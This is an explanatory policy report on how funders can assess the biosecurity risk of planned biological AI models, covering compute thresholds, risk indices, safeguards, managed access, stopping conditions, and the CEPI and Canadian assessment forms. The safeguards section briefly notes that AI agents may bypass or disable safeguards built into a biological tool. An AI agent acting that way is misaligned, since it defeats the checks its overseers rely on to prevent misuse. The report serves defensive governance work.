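The US government briefly used compute to decide which biological models it needed to know about. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, set two thresholds, quoted in *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (2024). One covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The other, a thousand times lower, covered models trained with more than 10²³ operations on "primarily biological sequence data". Developers of models above the lower threshold had to tell the federal government about their cybersecurity, red-teaming (attempts by testers to draw out harmful behaviour) and other risk management, according to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, interpreted the lower threshold as giving biological models more oversight than general-purpose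 ones.

The largest Evo 2 model exceeds this threshold by a factor of about 22. The 3-billion-parameter model reaches less than a fifth of it, and the fine-tuning run is far below it.

The reporting duty lasted less than 15 months, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. (Some accounts credit the revocation to Executive Order 14179. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, a hackathon paper by Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues (2026), correctly traces it to Executive Order 14148, issued a few days earlier.) Brixi and colleagues released their paper on Evo 2 in February 2025. A funder can still use 10²³ as its own threshold, but the order no longer imposes any duty at that level.

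Compute is still worth asking about because an applicant can estimate it before training, a reviewer can check it against the budget, and a high threshold spares most small projects the extra paperwork. A model's size can also affect how much it learns from its data, as Maiwald and colleagues found with viral proteins. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI* (2024) kept the 10²³ threshold as one of three reasons to examine a model more closely. The other two were highly sensitive training data and a developer's own claim that the model has a worrying ability.

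The case against relying on compute alone is stronger. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* accepts that compute strongly predicts what chatbots can do, but calls it an open question whether this holds for biological tools. Epoch AI finds that the top protein language models use about ten times as much training compute as the top specialised protein models, a group that includes AlphaFold. A threshold designed around language models may therefore miss a narrow tool that is very good at one dangerous task. EVEScape is an example, since a tool like it can be built with fewer than 10²³ operations.

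A fixed compute threshold also goes out of date. As algorithms and chips improve, developers can reach the same capability with less computing, so the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wanted regulators to revisit the threshold regularly. *(Training) Compute Thresholds* discusses "effective compute", which adjusts the raw figure for better algorithms. That would help in principle, but the figure would be much less simple, because a reviewer would have to estimate how much better the applicant's algorithm is. Biological models also may not keep growing towards any threshold. In *Announcing Expanded Biology AI Coverage*, Villalobos and Atanasov examined more than 360 biological models and found rapid growth from 2017 to 2021, followed by a notable slowdown.

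The old rule's wording also left gaps. A model trained mainly on laboratory measurements or protein structures might not count as using "primarily biological sequence data", even though Bloomfield and colleagues place measurements of how a virus behaves in the higher data tiers they propose.

Reviewers have good reason to ask more questions about a project that uses a lot of compute, but a low-compute project still warrants questions, especially if it starts from someone else's model.

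### From the design to what the model could do

Once reviewers know what the planned model is, they have to judge what it might enable. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* starts from categories that US policy already used for laboratory research. Broadly, these cover work that could make a pathogen more harmful, help it spread or infect new hosts, help it escape immunity, treatment or detection, make a population more susceptible, or bring back a pathogen that no longer exists in nature. For each category, the paper gives examples of "capabilities of concern", things an AI model might do that would contribute to such an outcome, but doesn't present them as complete.

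The paper gives priority to abilities that could lead to a pandemic in people, animals or plants. A toxin or a pathogen that doesn't spread can still kill many people, but the harm has a natural limit. Developers and evaluators also don't have the resources to test for every conceivable misuse. Most biological projects should therefore get through this part of the form quickly.

The paper also favors asking about capabilities over listing named pathogens. A team might study a harmless virus to predict which changes would let it infect new kinds of cells. The team can honestly answer "no" when a form asks whether the project involves a listed pathogen, but the answer may be different if the form asks whether the method could help someone widen the range of hosts a virus can infect. Lists are much easier to apply, though, and two reviewers will usually agree about whether a name appears on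 one. A form can use a list as a quick first check, provided that a "no" doesn't let the applicant skip the question about capabilities.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security recommends "review-based" assessments alongside testing. These can be done before training because they don't require anyone to test a model's outputs. At that stage, a reviewer can only forecast what the model will be able to do. They can begin by asking which capabilities of concern, if any, the planned inputs and outputs could serve. They can then find the most similar existing model, see how well it performs, and ask what the new project will change. More data on the same task, better labels or a much larger network would all suggest a more capable model, and connected tools could make that capability easier to use.

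One of the most revealing questions is how the team will measure success. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security gives the example of a model that predicts which new variants will evade existing vaccines. The benchmark that measures how useful the model is to vaccine designers also shows how useful it might be to someone who wants to cause harm. If the applicant promises to beat the best existing tool by a wide margin on that benchmark, the reviewer should take the promise seriously as an estimate of risk, because the applicant can't easily tell the funder that the model will perform well and then tell the safety reviewer that it won't.

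### The Global Risk Index

RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, used a more formal method to assess existing tools. Zakaria describes the steps in their Global Risk Index. The team defined eight categories:

- viral vector design
- protein engineering
- small biomolecule design
- genetic modification and genome design
- prediction of pathogen properties
- immune system modelling and vaccine design
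- prediction of how hosts and pathogens interact
- experimental design, simulation and automation

The team narrowed 1,131 tools found in a search down to 57 of the most advanced. It then rated each tool on its misuse-relevant capabilities and on its maturity and availability, and combined the ratings into one score. Including availability makes sense because a powerful tool that only its developers can run poses a different problem from one that anyone can download.

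RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 tools "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they need case-by-case follow-up. The other 29, or 51%, needed no immediate action. Several of the Red tools could do things such as predict mutations that may help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity, which again shows that predictive tools can be among the most worrying. More than 60% of the tools in the highest band were open source.

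The 23% of tools rated Red is a share of the 57 finalists, which were state-of-the-art tools, so it can't be applied to biological AI tools as a whole. Manlangit and colleagues report that the index doesn't name the finalists, and they think the names were withheld deliberately to avoid helping anyone who wants to misuse the tools. A reviewer therefore can't look up the tool most like the applicant's.

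A reviewer can still use the structure. The eight categories help classify a planned model, the design answers support a provisional judgement about its capabilities, and the applicant's release plan gives a first idea of its availability. The reviewer can't judge maturity until the model exists, because nobody knows beforehand how reliable it will be.

RAND is also developing a calculator for developers, who will enter a model's characteristics and their deployment plans and receive a risk estimate and suggested safeguards. RAND stresses that it won't be a safety certificate. If an applicant attaches the result to a form, the reviewer should check the answers that went into it, because the applicant will have supplied all of them.

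## What does the reviewer need to know about safeguards and release?

If a planned model could help someone cause serious harm, the reviewer needs to know what will make that less likely. A list such as "data filtering, restricted access and monitoring" doesn't show whether the team will do any of it. The form should require the applicant to state who is responsible for each safeguard, when it will be in place, how the team will test it, what it will cost and at what stage it works. The stage matters because a team loses control of some safeguards when it publishes its model.

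### While the model trains

The first safeguard is data filtering, which the applicant will already have described in the answers about training data. The team also has to keep the data, code and weights secure. Training software usually saves copies of the weights at intervals, so they can be stolen well before the model is finished. The applicant should say where the team will store those copies, who can open them, and when it will delete the ones it no longer needs. If someone steals the weights before the team has tested the model, the effect is the same as an open release that nobody has judged to be safe.

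If the project includes an AI agent, the applicant should list the programs, accounts and equipment it can reach, and name the person who can add to the list. For higher-risk work, the Frontier Model Forum suggests access restrictions, extra authorization, logs and human review. It also warns that agents may bypass or disable a safeguard built into a single biological tool. An answer that relies on the tool's own checks is therefore weak, especially if the agent can edit the tool's code. The team should also set limits outside the tool, for example by giving the agent an account that can't place orders.

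### In the finished model

Developers can train a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, but the results vary widely. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the least cautious model refused under 10% of dangerous biological queries and the most cautious refused almost all of them. The best open-weight model refused less than half. Since "the model will refuse harmful requests" could describe any of these models, the applicant should name the test, commit to a minimum refusal rate, and measure how many legitimate questions the model also refuses.

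Most biological tools can't refuse harmful requests the way a chatbot can. A chatbot can sometimes detect bad intent in the wording of a request, but a protein model receives only a string of amino acids, which doesn't reveal its intended use. Curtis, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI) on Safety Considerations*, add that a structure-prediction model that withholds some structures doesn't serve its scientific purpose. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that controls outside the model have to provide most of the protection.

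One safeguard is a separate program that screens what users enter or what the model returns. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold Server, for instance, blocks a small number of viral protein sequences. Most screening programs compare a sequence with a list of known threats, so they may miss a new design that resembles nothing on the list. The applicant should name the list and say who reviews a match and what happens to the request during the review.

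### At release

Managed access limits who can use the model, and monitoring shows what those users do with it. Even simple monitoring can help. Several experts interviewed for *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) favoured tracking the number or pattern of a user's queries, and the paper suggests extra identity checks for the heaviest users. Agents need a different kind of monitoring, since the warning signs may be spread across many tool calls and data requests. Both kinds need someone to read the alerts and have the authority to act on them.

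The sample answers below come from an invented project, a vaccine-design model that outside researchers will use on a university's servers. A chat assistant can run the model for them.

| Safeguard | Who is responsible | In place by | Test | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure storage for data, code and weights | Head of research computing | Before the data arrive | The security team tries to copy the weights out | Slower file transfers |
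| Limits on the assistant | Lead engineer | Before its first run | The team tells it to use blocked programs | Two weeks of engineering |
| Refusals by the assistant | Lead engineer | Before outside users join | Dangerous and legitimate questions, with both refusal rates reported | Some legitimate questions refused |
| Output screening | Biosafety officer | Before outside users join | A test set that the screening supplier provides | Staff time spent on false alarms |
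| Managed access | Access manager | Before applications open | Trial applications, some from small institutions | Half a salary each year |
| Monitoring | Access manager and a named deputy | From launch until the service closes | A colleague imitates suspicious use | Log storage and evening cover |

The last two safeguards cost money for as long as the model stays online, which may be for years after the grant ends. If the budget ends when training ends, the reviewer should ask who will pay for them.

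### Why the release plan decides which safeguards last

Carter and Butchello's framework, which NTI published in January 2026, starts with what each part of a model gives a user. The code, which contains the architecture and algorithms, may be enough for a journal's reviewers to judge what is new, but a user would need training data to turn it into a working model.

A competent user with the code, the data and enough computing power can train an equivalent model. A developer who publishes the code and data but withholds the weights is relying on the cost of training to stop others from doing this. That works for a very large model, but it offers little protection for one that a university group could train in about a week.

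The weights and code together are the finished model. Data filtering and trained refusals shape the weights, so a downloaded copy keeps their effects until someone weakens them by fine-tuning. After the download, the developer can't monitor what people do with their copies.

With hosted access, the user sends a request to the developer's server through an application programming interface (API), a channel that lets one program use another, and gets back only the answer. Because the weights stay on the server, the developer can log requests, screen outputs, suspend a user, or withdraw the model. Carter and Butchello therefore allow a hosted model to reach a wider group of users than a downloadable one.

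| Risk level | Example from the framework | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or small molecules | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | A broad foundation model trained on diverse sequences, with no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | Designs versions of a common gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity, and is unlikely to work for other viruses | The same, if they have a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
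| 4, high | Learned from the genomes of high-risk pathogens, with new laboratory data on how variants behave | The same, if a specific project requires it | The same, if they have a reason to use it |

The checks get stricter at each step. To count as identifiable and legitimate, a user needs a working email address or phone number and a link to a relevant institution or group. To confirm that the user has a reason to use the tool, the host might hold a video call and look for publications. To confirm that the user has a specific project, the host needs evidence such as grant documents or a conversation with a colleague who knows the plans.

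An applicant can propose a provisional level before training. Three features raise a tool's level: new experimental data, the ability to produce designs unlike anything in nature, and predictions that hold across many organisms. The applicant will already know about the data and can forecast the other two. Carter and Butchello want developers to consider the level early so that those with level 3 or 4 tools can build hosting into the project. They also acknowledge that nobody has established best practice for assigning levels, so the form should ask applicants to explain the level they propose.

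### How often developers describe a safeguard

*Biosecurity Statements Repository* (Shiying. H and ptnhean, 2025) collects about 10 to 20 examples of what developers of biological AI tools say and do about misuse, sorted by type of action, such as consulting experts, curating training data or testing for dual-use risk. It includes the original wording, which makes it useful to an applicant who has never written a biosecurity statement. The authors searched for tools that had such statements, so the repository can't show how common they are.

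Two larger counts can. In 2025, Villalobos and Atanasov found that fewer than 3% of more than 360 biological models had any safeguard. They had given priority to recent models at the frontier of capability, scale or scientific impact. (The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a figure of 3% of 375 tools, which probably comes from the same dataset.)

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers many more obscure models. The researchers searched for papers on models released since September 2024, found roughly 34,000 candidates, and used language models to filter them and extract details. They ended up with 1,196 models, of which 3.2% had a documented safeguard. Leading general-purpose language models made up more than half of those with safeguards. Excluding these language models, the share was 1.4%, or fewer than 20 models. Hanke and colleagues' figure of under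 1.5% appears to come from this count.

The researchers checked by hand every model that seemed to have a safeguard, but the language models may have missed others. Some developers may also have taken precautions without describing them in a paper. The true share is therefore probably somewhat higher than 1.4%, but safeguards would still be rare unless it were many times higher. The count doesn't measure how many of these models needed a safeguard.

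Epoch AI counted only concrete actions, not statements such as "we believe the benefits outweigh the risks" or promises to be responsible. Reviewers should apply the same rule when they read a form.

### The dispute over open release

Many biologists oppose restrictions on finished models. Curtis and colleagues, writing on behalf of people associated with Rosetta Commons, argue that researchers can't reproduce a result without the code and weights. They add that scientists have made advances by working with the internals of published models, which a hosted service would not allow. If a rule requires access controls that a small laboratory can't run, the laboratory's model may end up unavailable to anyone.

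They also surveyed their community and received between 48 and 54 answers to each question. Respondents disagreed widely about whether security concerns sometimes justify limiting access to protein design tools. Most doubted the reasons developers had given for past limits, but about half had seen at least one publication whose safety or security implications worried them. The sample is small for a community with hundreds of developers, and about three-quarters of the answers came from people at one European conference. Still, the survey shows that the dispute involves distrust of developers' motives as well as disagreement about the risk.

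Much of that distrust concerns AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules they bind to. *Nature* published the paper without the code. In *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, a report from the US research consortium EBRC, Rivera (2025) recounts scientists' complaints that even the peer reviewers couldn't see the code and that users could submit only ten jobs a day. After the scientists published an open letter, a Google DeepMind employee announced that the company would release the weights within six months, which made some of the scientists question the original reasons for withholding the weights. Carter and Butchello present the later arrangement as a good example of tiered access, since anyone can use a hosted version and academics can download the weights.

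Rivera concludes that managed access is not the right control for current biological design tools. Most academic groups can't afford to build and maintain a hosted service, and they don't have the expertise to decide which users to trust. Experts also don't agree on which misuse to prevent, so a developer can't tell which models need protection. But Rivera thinks riskier tools could appear soon, and wants the US national laboratories to have the capacity to host them.

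Supporters of tiered access reply that open weights are less accessible than they seem, because running them takes computing power and technical skill. A well-designed hosted service provides both, and some services let users fine-tune the model without seeing its weights. This answers part of the scientific objection, but not the part about working with a model's internals. The framework does allow full access for users who pass the checks, even at the higher levels, for purposes such as peer review.

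The argument about cost is mainly a reason for funders to pay for hosting, which Rivera and Carter and Butchello both recommend. The lack of agreed threats is a more serious problem, because without them two sensible people could put the same model at different levels. When the level is in dispute, a reviewer should take into account what the team can reverse. The team can release a hosted model's weights later, but it can't take back weights that people have downloaded. That favours starting with hosted access at levels 3 and 4. At level 1, both sides would publish everything. The hard cases are at level 2, where the framework calls for people to register before they download a broad foundation model, and many developers would see no reason for it.

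Curtis and colleagues would put more effort into screening orders for synthetic DNA, because a design on a computer can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it. Rivera also supports screening, but points out that it is one of the last chances to stop a threat. An applicant shouldn't list screening as a safeguard for the project, because the team doesn't control what DNA suppliers do.

### Researchers whom access rules may shut out

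A check for an institutional email address is easier to pass at a famous university than at a new institute or a small public health laboratory. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that tests of legitimacy often favour established, well-funded institutions and are particularly likely to disadvantage researchers in the Global South. Some of these researchers work where outbreaks start and may need a vaccine tool most urgently.

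As remedies, the interviewed experts proposed that the host accept a reasonable explanation when the usual documents are missing, have a person instead of software judge the application, and make access free or cheap. The host's location also matters, because scientists in some countries may be unable or unwilling to use a service run by the US government.

Rivera recommends a "passport" modelled on the one the NIH uses for its All of Us health data. Researchers would complete screening and training once, instead of applying again for each project. But All of Us also requires the researcher's institution to sign a contract, and a passport with the same rule wouldn't help scientists whose institutions can't or won't sign.

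CEPI faces this problem with its Pandemic Preparedness Engine, a planned AI platform for vaccine development with tiered access for users around the world. Carter and Olsen, in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, want clear, objective criteria set in advance. In March 2026, CEPI and the World Health Organization's Africa office held a workshop in Nairobi, where participants asked for decisions that take account of local context and for governance that represents the people affected. These aims pull in different directions, since a fixed rule is predictable but may not fit an unusual applicant. A host could publish the criteria and also let people who don't meet them explain their case to a person. The form should ask whether the team has planned for this, how quickly it will answer an application, and who hears an appeal. (Carter is an author of both this plan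 and the NTI framework, so CEPI's approach isn't independent support for it.)

### Stopping conditions

A stopping condition is a result or event, written down before training, that requires the team to pause work until a named person or committee allows it to continue. It is stricter than an "if-then" commitment to add a safeguard, because work must stop.

By the time a team gets a worrying result, it has spent most of its money and may have a paper half written, so it will be tempted to decide that the result isn't so serious. A team that set the limit beforehand can't move it without the reviewer noticing. Curtis and colleagues similarly suggest borrowing from preregistration, the practice of committing to a plan of analysis before seeing the results. In December 2024, they knew of no biological model whose developers had defined in advance which results would require action.

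A usable answer about when the applicant will stop gives the measurement, the limit, when the test will happen, who decides and exactly what stops. "We will stop if we find unacceptable risks" specifies none of these. An applicant might instead write: "We will test the model halfway through training. If it outperforms the best public tool at predicting immune escape by more than the margin stated below, we will pause training and keep the weights on the secure server. The biosafety committee will decide within ten working days whether we may continue."

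Comparing the model with an existing public tool is a practical way to set the limit, because there is no agreed absolute level of danger for most biological capabilities. The comparison also focuses the decision on what the new model would add to the abilities people already have. Setting the limit still requires judgement, because the team will have to pause a useful project needlessly if it is too low, and the condition will never apply if it is too high.

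Some stopping conditions don't depend on the model's capabilities. The team could agree to pause if the data filter misses more records than they said it would, if someone outside the project gets hold of the weights, or if the hosted service isn't ready when training ends. These events are much easier to recognise than a dangerous capability, so even a small project with no budget for specialist testing can commit to these conditions.

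## How do forms turn answers into a decision?

Forms differ in how they use an applicant's answers about the data, design and safeguards to decide whether a project goes ahead. CEPI's form collects short answers and a few scores, and CEPI's staff then choose one of five outcomes. The Canadian government calculates a risk level using fixed weights. A process for access to British medical images uses no score.

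### When applicants must complete CEPI's form

CEPI published its first biosecurity policy in early 2026 and planned to apply it first to new awardees. *Strengthening biosecurity and biosafety oversight*, by Shallcross and Hebbeler, who both work on biosecurity at CEPI, says the policy aims to ensure that the benefits of CEPI-supported research always outweigh the risks. The policy has nine requirements, and applicants report how they meet each one in a self-assessment that their biosecurity manager signs. Under the ninth, CEPI tells applicants to complete the AI form if they are "using or developing AI tools to predict or modify viral sequences".

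The introduction to CEPI's form, *AI tool risk identification*, sets a different condition from the self-assessment. The form covers projects that develop AI tools, including language models, biological AI tools, software that connects the two, and agents. A team that uses somebody else's model to modify a viral sequence meets the self-assessment's condition but perhaps not the form's. A team that builds a model to improve vaccine manufacturing may meet only the form's condition. The form is short, so an applicant who meets either condition would do best to complete it.

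The form is dated 2 February 2026, but in April CEPI's resource page still listed an AI risk identification template among documents in development, so few applicants may have used the form by then.

CEPI's biosecurity team and a scientist or technical team review the answers. For higher-risk projects, the CEPI staff managing the project must also consult the biosecurity team, which may ask for more information or more safeguards. CEPI may require outside experts to evaluate tools, software or data with a potentially high or uncertain risk. Including uncertain risk is useful because a reviewer can ask for an evaluation without first showing that the tool is dangerous. If the experts need to test the finished model, CEPI has to make that test a condition of the award.

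CEPI may also require managed access "where necessary", and it may pay for work to reduce the risks. It hasn't tied any of these measures to a score, so applicants can't tell in advance whether they will need an outside evaluation. They should budget provisionally for one if the answer to either misuse question is high.

### The form, filled in for a vaccine project

In this invented example, a university team wants to make a vaccine that clinics can store without a refrigerator. The team will fine-tune an existing protein model to predict which small changes help one vaccine protein survive heat. A laboratory will then make the changed proteins and heat them to check the predictions. The vaccine protein is a copy of one from a virus, so the team completes the form.

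| Item on the form | Invented answer |
|---|---|
| AI tool | A biological AI tool, version 1, fine-tuned from a public protein model |
| Software developer | The university team |
| Expected use on the computer | Ranking changes to one vaccine protein by predicted heat stability |
| Anticipated applications | Preclinical testing |
| Laboratory or animal work | Yes. The laboratory will make 40 isolated proteins and will not handle live virus |
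| Could the work create a virus with enhanced epidemic or pandemic potential? | No |
| 1. Misuse by an expert (1 to 4) | 2, minimal increase in likelihood of harm. Public tools already make similar predictions |
| 2. Barrier for a non-expert (1 to 4) | 2, minimally lowered. The tool will have a simple web page |
| 3. Autonomy (1 to 4) | 1, entirely non-autonomous. A scientist enters every query and chooses what to test |
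| 4. Benefit against risk (1 to 5) | 1, benefits greatly outweigh risks. More clinics could stock the vaccine |
| Fully open-source release | No. Partner laboratories will use the web page |
| 5. Safeguards | Restricted interface, selected training data, and a web page that accepts only this protein. A colleague will try to get round that limit, with a week of staff time budgeted. No outside test |
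| 6. Residual risk (1 to 5) | Laboratory work 5, likelihood of harm 2, barrier to harm 2, autonomy 1, benefit against risk 1 |
| Statement | Signed and dated by the lead researcher |

In the first scored question, CEPI asks whether an expert could use the tool to cause harm more efficiently, quickly or easily than with existing tools or techniques. The comparison matters because almost any biological tool could contribute something to a harmful project. An applicant should name the existing tool and explain the difference. The vaccine team begins to do this when it mentions public tools. For examples of misuse, CEPI refers applicants to the RAND and CLTR rubric and to guidance from NIST.

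The second question covers both accidents and deliberate harm by people without expertise. The two scores can differ a lot. A powerful model that only specialists can install might help experts but not beginners, while a chat assistant that runs old, familiar tools might mainly help beginners. The vaccine team gives itself a 2 for the web page, which is fair even though the underlying predictions aren't new.

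Answers to the autonomy question range from a tool that relies entirely on human instruction to one that works with little or no guidance. The right answer can change even if the model doesn't. CEPI's planned Pandemic Preparedness Engine will use agents, and Carter and Olsen describe risk assessments and guardrails for the AI models that go into it. If CEPI added the heat-stability predictor to such a platform, an agent could enter the queries instead of the scientist described in the form. The team's answer of 1 should therefore apply only to the web page, and they should complete the form again before anyone connects an agent.

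In the fourth question, applicants weigh the benefits against the risks. A score of 3 means the two are about equal, and a 5 means the risks greatly outweigh the benefits. If the benefits of CEPI's research must always outweigh the risks, a project that scores 3 or higher fails the policy's aim and needs a new plan, but the form has no cut-off. Few applicants are likely to give their own project a score that should lead to its rejection.

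One of the ready-made answers in the safeguards table, "harmful data excluded", is too vague, for the reasons given in the discussion of training data. The table's best question is whether the proposal includes safety testing for the tool and a budget for that testing. The vaccine team can't answer this with a general promise, because a reviewer can check the budget for the week of staff time.

By signing, the lead researcher confirms that the answers are an accurate summary and promises to tell CEPI about changes in the assessed risk as soon as reasonably possible. The team decides what counts as a change in risk, so it could switch to a much larger starting model, conclude that the risk hadn't changed, and not tell CEPI. A promise to report any change of starting model, dataset or release plan would be easier to enforce.

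### How to combine the scores

The residual-risk table ends with a box for an overall rating, but CEPI gives no rule for filling it in. The vaccine team's five scores have a mean of 2.2 and a maximum of 5. Two applicants with identical answers could therefore report different risks, fairly low if one used the mean and the highest possible if the other used the maximum.

The 5 comes from the laboratory row, where the only labelled options are "No" at 1 and "Yes" at 5, so heating a few isolated proteins gets the same score as the most hazardous laboratory work. If the rating were simply the highest score, every project with a laboratory would get a 5, and the rating would no longer separate dangerous projects from harmless ones.

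Taking the mean causes a different problem. Compare the vaccine team with a second invented project, which involves no laboratory work but would significantly help an expert cause harm:

| Method | Vaccine project: 5, 2, 2, 1, 1 | Software-only project: 1, 4, 3, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all five scores | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Maximum of all five scores | 5 | 4 |
| Maximum of the two misuse scores | 2 | 4 |

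The mean scores are equal because the software-only project gets lower risk scores for having no laboratory and needing a person to run it. Neither makes the model less useful to an expert who wants to misuse it. Using the maximum score is even worse in this case, since it ranks the vaccine project above the software-only project, which is the one a reviewer should worry about.

The scales don't match either. The questions about misuse, barriers and autonomy stop at 4, but the summary runs to 5. An applicant who chose the worst rating for misuse could copy the 4 into the summary or enter a 5, the worst rating there. Rescaling the four-point answers to five points would turn each of the vaccine team's 2s into 2.33 and raise its mean from 2.2 to 2.33. That hardly matters for this project, but the same conversion turns a 4 into a 5, which a reviewer might treat very differently.

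Even with matching scales, averaging treats the step from "no change" to "minimal increase" as equal to the step from "moderate" to "significant". These labels stand for judgements, and nobody has measured the distance between them. The mean also mixes benefits with risks. A large benefit may justify accepting a risk, but it doesn't make the model less dangerous.

A better rule would use the higher of the two misuse scores as the headline rating. A "yes" to the laboratory question would send the project to a biosafety reviewer, and the reviewer would read the autonomy and benefit scores separately. Until CEPI adopts a rule, applicants should explain in the comment box how they chose the overall rating. The vaccine team might write, "2. The 5 for laboratory work refers to tests on isolated proteins, with no live virus."

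Reviewers also need to know which scores take account of safeguards. According to its heading, the summary gives scores after safeguards, so the earlier scores presumably apply before them, though CEPI doesn't say so. The vaccine team gave the same scores in both places. This may be accurate, since a limit on one web page makes little difference to a risk that was already minimal. If an applicant's score falls from 4 to 1, the reviewer should ask which safeguard lowered it and what happens if that safeguard fails.

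### CEPI's five possible outcomes

After reading the form, CEPI records one or more of these outcomes:

- The applicant must supply more information.
- CEPI rejects the proposed tool, activity and safeguards.
- The level of risk calls for further evaluation by CEPI's governance.
- CEPI agrees in principle, but the project needs extra oversight, with its risks tracked in the project's risk register, before CEPI releases funding.
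- CEPI accepts the project with the information and safeguards provided.

No rating leads automatically to any of these. The reviewers use their own judgement, so a careless average of the ratings won't by itself get a project approved. But applicants can't see how much risk CEPI will accept, and two reviewers may treat the same answers differently. Each outcome has a space for "Yes/No/Comment", which may be the only place the reviewers explain their reasons. CEPI doesn't specify what happens when the biosecurity team and the technical team disagree.

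A request for more information is the sensible outcome for the vaccine project on first reading. "A public protein model" doesn't identify the starting model, so the reviewer can't tell whether its developers left viral proteins out of the training data. If the team names the model and version and nothing worrying emerges, CEPI could accept the project. The software-only project belongs in the third or fourth category unless its team changes the plan.

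Approval doesn't end the oversight. CEPI expects all projects to update their risk registers regularly and to report to its monitoring and advisory group.

### What the form leaves out, and what its brevity gains

CEPI's form has no separate fields for the number of weights, the training compute, the list of datasets or the security of the weights. An applicant could cover some of these in other fields, since the name of a well-known model may reveal its size and the form lists cybersecurity as an example of "other safety measures". But if an applicant omits them, no box is left empty, so the reviewer has to notice what is missing.

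Suppose the vaccine team planned to train a new model with 40 billion weights on every viral protein it could find. It might describe the collection as "selected data" and still give itself the same scores. If it kept the weights on a drive the whole department could open, the form would not show this. The access options also mention open-source code but not weights, although someone who downloads the weights gets far more than someone who reads the code.

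A few extra lines would fill most of these gaps. For the original vaccine project, they might read:

- **Size:** 650 million weights.
- **Compute:** 3.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for fine-tuning on 100 million tokens. The starting model's developers have not published their figure.
- **Datasets:** one public collection of protein stability measurements, with its version and licence, and the team's own 40 measurements.
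- **Weights:** on an encrypted university server that three named people can open.

The compute figure comes from the formula given earlier, and the run would take about 16 minutes on the chip assumed there. The reviewer should ask about the starting model because the run is so short.

The form's brevity still has advantages. CEPI funds partners in many countries, and Shallcross and Hebbeler say that biosecurity practice varies between places and institutions. They also want to avoid adding administrative work. A small vaccine laboratory with no AI security specialist can probably complete this form, and a reviewer can read all of it instead of searching for the few answers that matter. CEPI's staff can also copy sections into a call for proposals and reuse parts of the form after the award.

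A short form works best if the reviewer asks for more detail whenever a project looks risky. In CEPI's process, the main signs of risk are the applicant's own scores, so a team that underrates its model's risk may never get the technical questions that would have exposed the mistake. Those four extra lines are worth including on every applicant's form because the answers depend less on how worried the applicant is.

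### Canada's assessment and its computed level

Canadian federal departments use a questionnaire that leaves much less to the reviewer's judgement. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. Every answer has a fixed value. The department adds the risk points to get a raw score, and the rule then depends on the mitigation score:

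- Below 80% of the maximum mitigation score, the raw score stands.
- At 80% or above, the department deducts 15% from the raw score.

The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the level: I for 0% to 25%, II for 26% to 50%, III for 51% to 75%, and IV for 76% to 100%.

A hypothetical system that ranks applications for a public benefit has a raw score of 90, and the department is deciding whether to add one more safeguard.

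| Step | With 61 mitigation points | With 62 mitigation points |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the 77 available | 79.2% | 80.5% |
| Deduction from the raw score | 0 | 13.5 |
| Final score | 90 | 76.5 |
| Share of the 169 available | 53.3% | 45.3% |
| Level | III | II |

One point moves the system down a level. Until the government amended it in June 2025, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required approval from the deputy head, the senior official who runs the department, for a Level III system but not for a Level II system. At the higher levels, a person also had to make the final decision in each case. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists stronger senior-level accountability and more detailed questions about systems and algorithms among the 2025 changes.

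The 80% threshold also has the odd effect that a department with 61 mitigation points gets the same result as one with none. But the deduction is modest. It can never lower a system by more than one level, and a system with the maximum raw score would still be at 85%, well inside Level IV. This limit is sensible because it stops a department from using a long list of safeguards to make a very risky system look harmless.

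The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps manage work on claims gives a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. The department got no deduction for its mitigation measures, but the system was still at Level I, where the directive required no peer review. The assessment used an older version of the questionnaire. A score of 30 would still be Level I today, at about 18% of the current maximum of 169.

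Fixed weights have an advantage over CEPI's empty rating box because two people who enter the same answers get the same level. The tool also explains the level, and the department must publish the final result. But a wrong answer can still produce a wrong level, and the World Privacy Forum (2024) points out that Canada's process relies on self-assessment, as do similar tools from the Government of Dubai and Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology in Ghana.

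The Canadian instructions also require a department that doesn't know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about mitigation, since the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but it means that an unknown risk is scored as a low one. That would be dangerous in a review before training, because a team at the start of a project will have many unknowns and its first score may be too low. CEPI's approach is better on this point, because an uncertain risk can be a reason for an outside evaluation.

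Canada reduces the problem by requiring departments to complete the assessment twice. The first is at the start of the design phase, which can be before any training, and the second is before the system goes into production, to check that the answers describe what they built. Departments must also update it on a schedule and when the system's functions or scope change. A funder that reviews only the plan wouldn't check the answers against the finished system.

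The government's weights suit a system that helps decide who gets a benefit. Questions about data and impact account for 107 of the 169 risk points (63%), while questions about the algorithm account for 15 (9%). The impact questions cover people's rights, health, privacy and economic interests, along with harm to ecosystems. A reviewer of biological AI tools would need different questions and new weights. Nobody has a record of past misuse from which to calculate those weights, so the points could look precise but be based on guesses.

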